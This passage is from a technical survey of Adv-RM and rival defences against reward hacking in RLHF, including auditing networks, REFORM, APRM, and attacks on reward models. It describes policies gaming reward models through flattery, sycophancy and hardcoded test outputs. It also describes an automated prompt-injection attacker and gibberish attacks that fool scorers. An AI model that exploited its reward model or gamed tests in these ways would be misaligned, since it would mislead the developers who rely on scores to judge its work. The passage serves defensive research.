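The compute count includes three reward models: the original and its two adversarially retrained versions. It omits the second reward model that the attack requires and the third attack, which is needed to show that the attack fails after two rounds of retraining. Adding one run of each brings the total to 896 A100 hours, four times the compute of plain RLHF.

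Adv-RM's relative overhead shrinks if a developer uses the same reward model to train several policies. By the published figures, a hardened reward model takes 480 A100 hours to produce and an ordinary one takes 32, but training each policy takes 192 hours with either. Over ten policies, Adv-RM would add about 23% to the total compute.

### Gaps in the experiments

Bukharin and colleagues retrained only reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three large ones they had attacked. The small models were also much less accurate to begin with. The conventional 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.3 on RewardBench, while Wang and colleagues had obtained 91.5 from a 70-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same human preferences. It is therefore unknown whether about 1,000 pairs, or two rounds, would be enough to remove the flaws found in the large models.

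The robustness test used the same attack as the training. Over successive rounds, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed fewer and fewer of Adv-RM's attacks on the hardened reward models. This shows that the models learned to resist that attack. Errors shared with the second reward model would go unnoticed in every round, and a different kind of attack might expose errors outside Adv-RM's search.

The RLHF results are better evidence of general robustness, because an ordinary policy searches differently from the adversarial policy. Training with the hardened reward model still stayed stable for longer, which suggests that the model had lost some flaws that normal optimization would also have found. However, the policies had no more parameters than the reward models, which made this an easier test for the reward models if larger policies are better at finding errors.

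### Code release and later use

The work is also the last chapter of Bukharin's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (2025), which is dated two weeks after the paper's revised version. An earlier chapter covers the related problem of learning a reward function when some human annotations are corrupted. The dblp bibliography lists the Adv-RM paper only as a preprint.

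Bukharin and colleagues promised in the paper to release all code and data. The abstract on the preprint's web page doesn't include that promise, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no official repository or dataset. Anyone reproducing the results must therefore reconstruct the method from the text and decide details such as the sign of the penalty $C$ for themselves.

NVIDIA's later reports describe a different approach to reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring and ranking them. NVIDIA chose it because several studies had found that such models generalize better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses largely the same method.

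Policies can still exploit generative reward models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect, but they used much smaller models and a different kind of reward model. In response to the problem, the Ultra team trained a larger generative reward model on more data. After each RLHF run, they also used internal benchmarks to find weaknesses in the policy and collected data to correct them. This process resembles Adv-RM's repeated rounds, but it does not train a model to attack the reward model.

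*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) use versions of the Ultra reward model trained to reason more briefly. None of these five reports describes adversarial training of the reward model in its account of RLHF. The Ultra team did use an automated attacker, but to protect agents against malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. One model rewrote each hidden instruction until another model obeyed it, and the team kept only the successful attacks. A program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action, so the method doesn't need a second reward model to judge success.

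## Where the method's protection runs out

Adv-RM relies on the second reward model to recognize bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of this choice is that the attack may miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it.

### Errors that both reward models share

This could happen with flattery. Suppose annotators tended to prefer responses that praised them, and two reward models learned this preference from their choices. If a response calls a user's hopeless business plan brilliant, both models score it highly, say $R_1=2$ and $R_2=1.5$. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, as in the earlier example, the adversarial policy's reward is $2-15=-13$. It would get a higher reward, 0.5, for an unremarkable response with $R_1=0.5$ and $R_2=0$.

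Training therefore steers the policy away from flattery, and the filter would discard any flattering response the policy still wrote, so the new training data contains no pair in which a response is rejected for flattery. The pairs could even reinforce the bias slightly, because the chosen responses come from those the target RM already scores above average.

A different weight or threshold would not solve the problem. Write each score as the sum of true quality $q$, an error $c$ that both models share, and an error $u_1$ or $u_2$ that belongs to one model alone. Then

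$$R_1-\lambda R_2=(1-\lambda)(q+c)+u_1-\lambda u_2$$

True quality $q$ and the shared error $c$ appear only as the sum $q+c$, including in the threshold condition. Adv-RM therefore cannot tell a terrible response with a large shared error from a mediocre response with none. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved the general result that no calculation from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share and that varies from response to response. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about the errors.

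More reward models help only with errors that they do not share. If the errors of $J$ models have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error in their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred models reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Using a stronger judge to estimate true quality can also mislead developers, because the judge's random errors look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges with independent errors can remove this distortion, and they suggest pairing different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a language model.

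Reward models share errors in practice. In the helpfulness preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF, the share rose to roughly 50%, whether the policy was trained against any of three ensemble members or the whole ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when a policy was trained against an ensemble, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about borderline cases, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

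A second reward model with a different training history should share fewer errors with the target, but Bukharin and colleagues used one from another developer only when they attacked Skywork-Gemma 27B.

### Auditing the reward model's activations

The main outside test of Adv-RM comes from a paper on a rival defence, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). This defence leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a small network, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's activations, the numbers in the layer just before the score, to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

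The Auditor trains against a policy called the Hacker, which earns reward for high scores and for responses that the Auditor classifies as genuine. Examples of genuine responses come from the preferred responses in the preference data, after a check against a ground-truth measure for the task. Examples of exploits are harder to choose, because a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues select them by

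$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in activation space with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is 1 when the two directions are the same.

For example, if the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 3 and the Hacker's response 6, then $G=1.5$. With $C=0.9$, the Hacker's response looks like another improvement of the usual kind, so $S$ is 0.15. With $C=0.1$, the high score has some other cause, so $S$ is 1.35.

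During RLHF, the Auditor scales down suspect rewards:

$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

Here $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model barely separated the two groups, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a response at the genuine average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the exploit average keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive rewards, because scaling down a negative score would raise it.

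The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. Lower is better for both of these percentages, and higher is better for the helpfulness score.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no RLHF | 34.1 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
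| Plain RLHF | 67.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| RLHF with a stronger constraint (KL penalty) | 53.8 | 43.7 | 70.1 |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8 | 40.6 | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 32.3 | 70.4 |
| Auditing | 36.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 |

These figures are also independent evidence that Adv-RM works. It removed 60% of the sycophancy and 39% of the code gaming that plain RLHF had added to the SFT model, and it did better than the ensemble and the KL penalty in every column. Auditing removed 93% of the added sycophancy and 73% of the added code gaming, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

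Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's shortfall to biases that both of its reward models share, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The Hacker needs no second reward model, so shared biases don't prevent it from finding exploits. Yet retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses improved on Adv-RM by only 4.5 points for sycophancy and 4.1 for code gaming. The remaining 6.7 and 13.9 points of auditing's lead appeared only when the Auditor also adjusted rewards during RLHF.

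Beigi and colleagues describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas their Auditor checks every response. But they freeze the Auditor before RLHF begins, so a policy that trains for long enough might learn to get around it too.

The size of auditing's lead over Adv-RM is uncertain because the comparison comes from the paper that proposed the auditing method. That paper describes Adv-RM in one sentence and lists detailed settings only for its own method. It does not give the second RM, the weight $\lambda$, or the number of adversarial pairs or rounds. Bukharin and colleagues found that the numbers of pairs and rounds both affect the final policy, so a poorly tuned version of Adv-RM could do noticeably worse.

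Auditing may also miss flattery that annotators like. The direction from rejected to preferred responses would then point partly towards flattery, so a flattering exploit would have a high $C$ and might never become a training example. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that follow this direction or stem from the preference data. Detection also transfers better between some types of exploit than others. Auditors trained on sycophancy and on excessive length detected each other's exploits fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

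### Other evidence that a response is bad

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, replace the second RM with a policy that has learned to write bad responses. Their method, REFORM, trains this policy on preference data with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. At each step of generation, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them using both the target RM's score for the partial response and the policy's own probabilities. This produces bad responses that the target RM scores highly. REFORM also runs the search in reverse to find good responses that the RM underrates, which Adv-RM does not do.

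REFORM searches for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, adds those the reward model misjudges to the dataset, making it about 10% larger, and retrains the model. On average, the retrained model handled padding, repetition and misspellings in the test responses better, but capital letters slightly worse. In the ACL 2026 version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average robustness improvement of 35–45%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but each test set had only 512 pairs, so chance could explain both drops.

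REFORM could find some errors that Adv-RM's two reward models share. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment may be one example, because annotators had shown no preference for them and the error came from how the reward models extrapolated. But REFORM is unlikely to find errors that come from the annotators' choices. If annotators liked flattery, for example, a policy trained on swapped labels would learn to avoid it.

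REFORM outperformed simpler searches most clearly at finding good responses with low scores. It did about as well as they did at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the kind Adv-RM targets. Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, but not with Adv-RM.

A reference solution is stronger evidence than either a second RM or swapped labels. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) covers reward models that judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In its method, APRM, a generator alters a correct step from a reference solution. Automatic checks require the altered step to stay close to the original in length and wording, then test its algebra, numbers and units to decide whether it is wrong. According to the paper's 2026 ICML conference summary, these checks need neither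 a person nor a large AI judge.

The generator gains a point if the reward model accepts a wrong step, gets nothing if the reward model rejects it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The two models take turns training, and the generator's errors become subtler. On a problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights.

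One baseline, labelled "ARM", is Adv-RM adapted to judge steps. The appendix cites Bukharin and colleagues and describes the same main components: two reward models with different random seeds, a generator trained with RLOO, and a z-score cutoff of 1.96. The table compares how accurately two language models solved problems when guided by each reward model. The column without a reward model uses a vote among five attempts. The averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because some of the paper's printed averages do not match them.

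| Solver | Benchmark | No reward model | Adapted Adv-RM | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | MATH500 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.4 |
| | OlympiadBench | 83.9 | 77.6 | 89.4 |
| | Average of five | 75.3 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MATH500 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| | OlympiadBench | 48.7 | 61.0 | 90.7 |
| | Average of five | 51.9 | 59.9 | 81.8 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the adapted Adv-RM was hardly better than voting, and on OlympiadBench it was worse. This may be due as much to the adaptation as to the method. Bukharin and colleagues designed Adv-RM for whole responses, whose faults can be much more obvious than an error in a mathematical step. A low score from a reward model trained on the same data is weak evidence that a step is wrong.

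This comparison also comes from the rival method's paper, and the two methods were trained on different datasets, so it does not show how much of APRM's lead comes from the reference solutions. The checks also cannot be used on most open-ended prompts, which have no reference solution. Even in mathematics, APRM missed errors such as applying a theorem whose conditions do not hold.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

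*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their hardened reward models with standard attacks on language models. Tamber and colleagues studied several models that score text, including search models and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Most of their attacks edit a rejected response for up to 512 steps, stopping once it outscores the chosen one.

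Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. The problem was clearest in the search models. When Tamber and colleagues trained a search-ranking model to resist inserted text, some attacks that edit existing words became slightly more successful.

Protection carried over to other attacks better in the reward model, but unevenly. Training against token swaps chosen using the model's gradients also reduced the success rate of attacks that used simple typing errors and word changes, from 93.3% to 73.7%. Attacks that used swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%.

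Tamber and colleagues then combined training on simple text errors, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences, and small disturbances to tokens' numerical representations. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the reward model in percent, with the average number of editing steps in parentheses.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text errors | 93.3 (98) | 62.7 (276) |
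| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3 (94) | 64.7 (272) |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3 (49) | 97.0 (83) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33 | 0.03 |

The last attack counts as successful when the unrelated sentence raises the score of a good response. The other success rates remain high partly because the attacker can try so many edits. Combined training still made these attacks take more steps, about 70% more even for the swaps proposed by a language model, and the success rates don't reflect this progress.

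Hardening the reward models greatly improved their resistance to deliberate attacks, but it improved the quality of responses after RLHF only modestly. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with ordinary and hardened reward models, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the responses. The policy trained with the hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% at a KL coefficient of 0.01, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% at 0.02. These results are for medium-strength training, and stronger training did about equally well. Policies trained with hardened reward models also had higher average scores from the judge, by a statistically significant margin, and those policies tended to stay closer to their starting point.

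The shuffled-vocabulary attack by Zhang and colleagues is a more extreme case because it produces gibberish. On the top-ranked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, its outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers every time, and outputs from a second version of the attack did so in 97.6% of cases. On a related reward model built on Qwen3, the two versions succeeded in 92.9% and 97.9% of cases.

Adding random gibberish to the training data would probably not help much, because the reward models already rank it far below GPT-5's answers and would learn almost nothing from comparing the two. Useful examples would have to be found by searching for strings that the model overrates. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on such examples to future work. Neither they nor Tamber and colleagues tested a reward model trained with Adv-RM, so how well such a model would resist these attacks is unknown.
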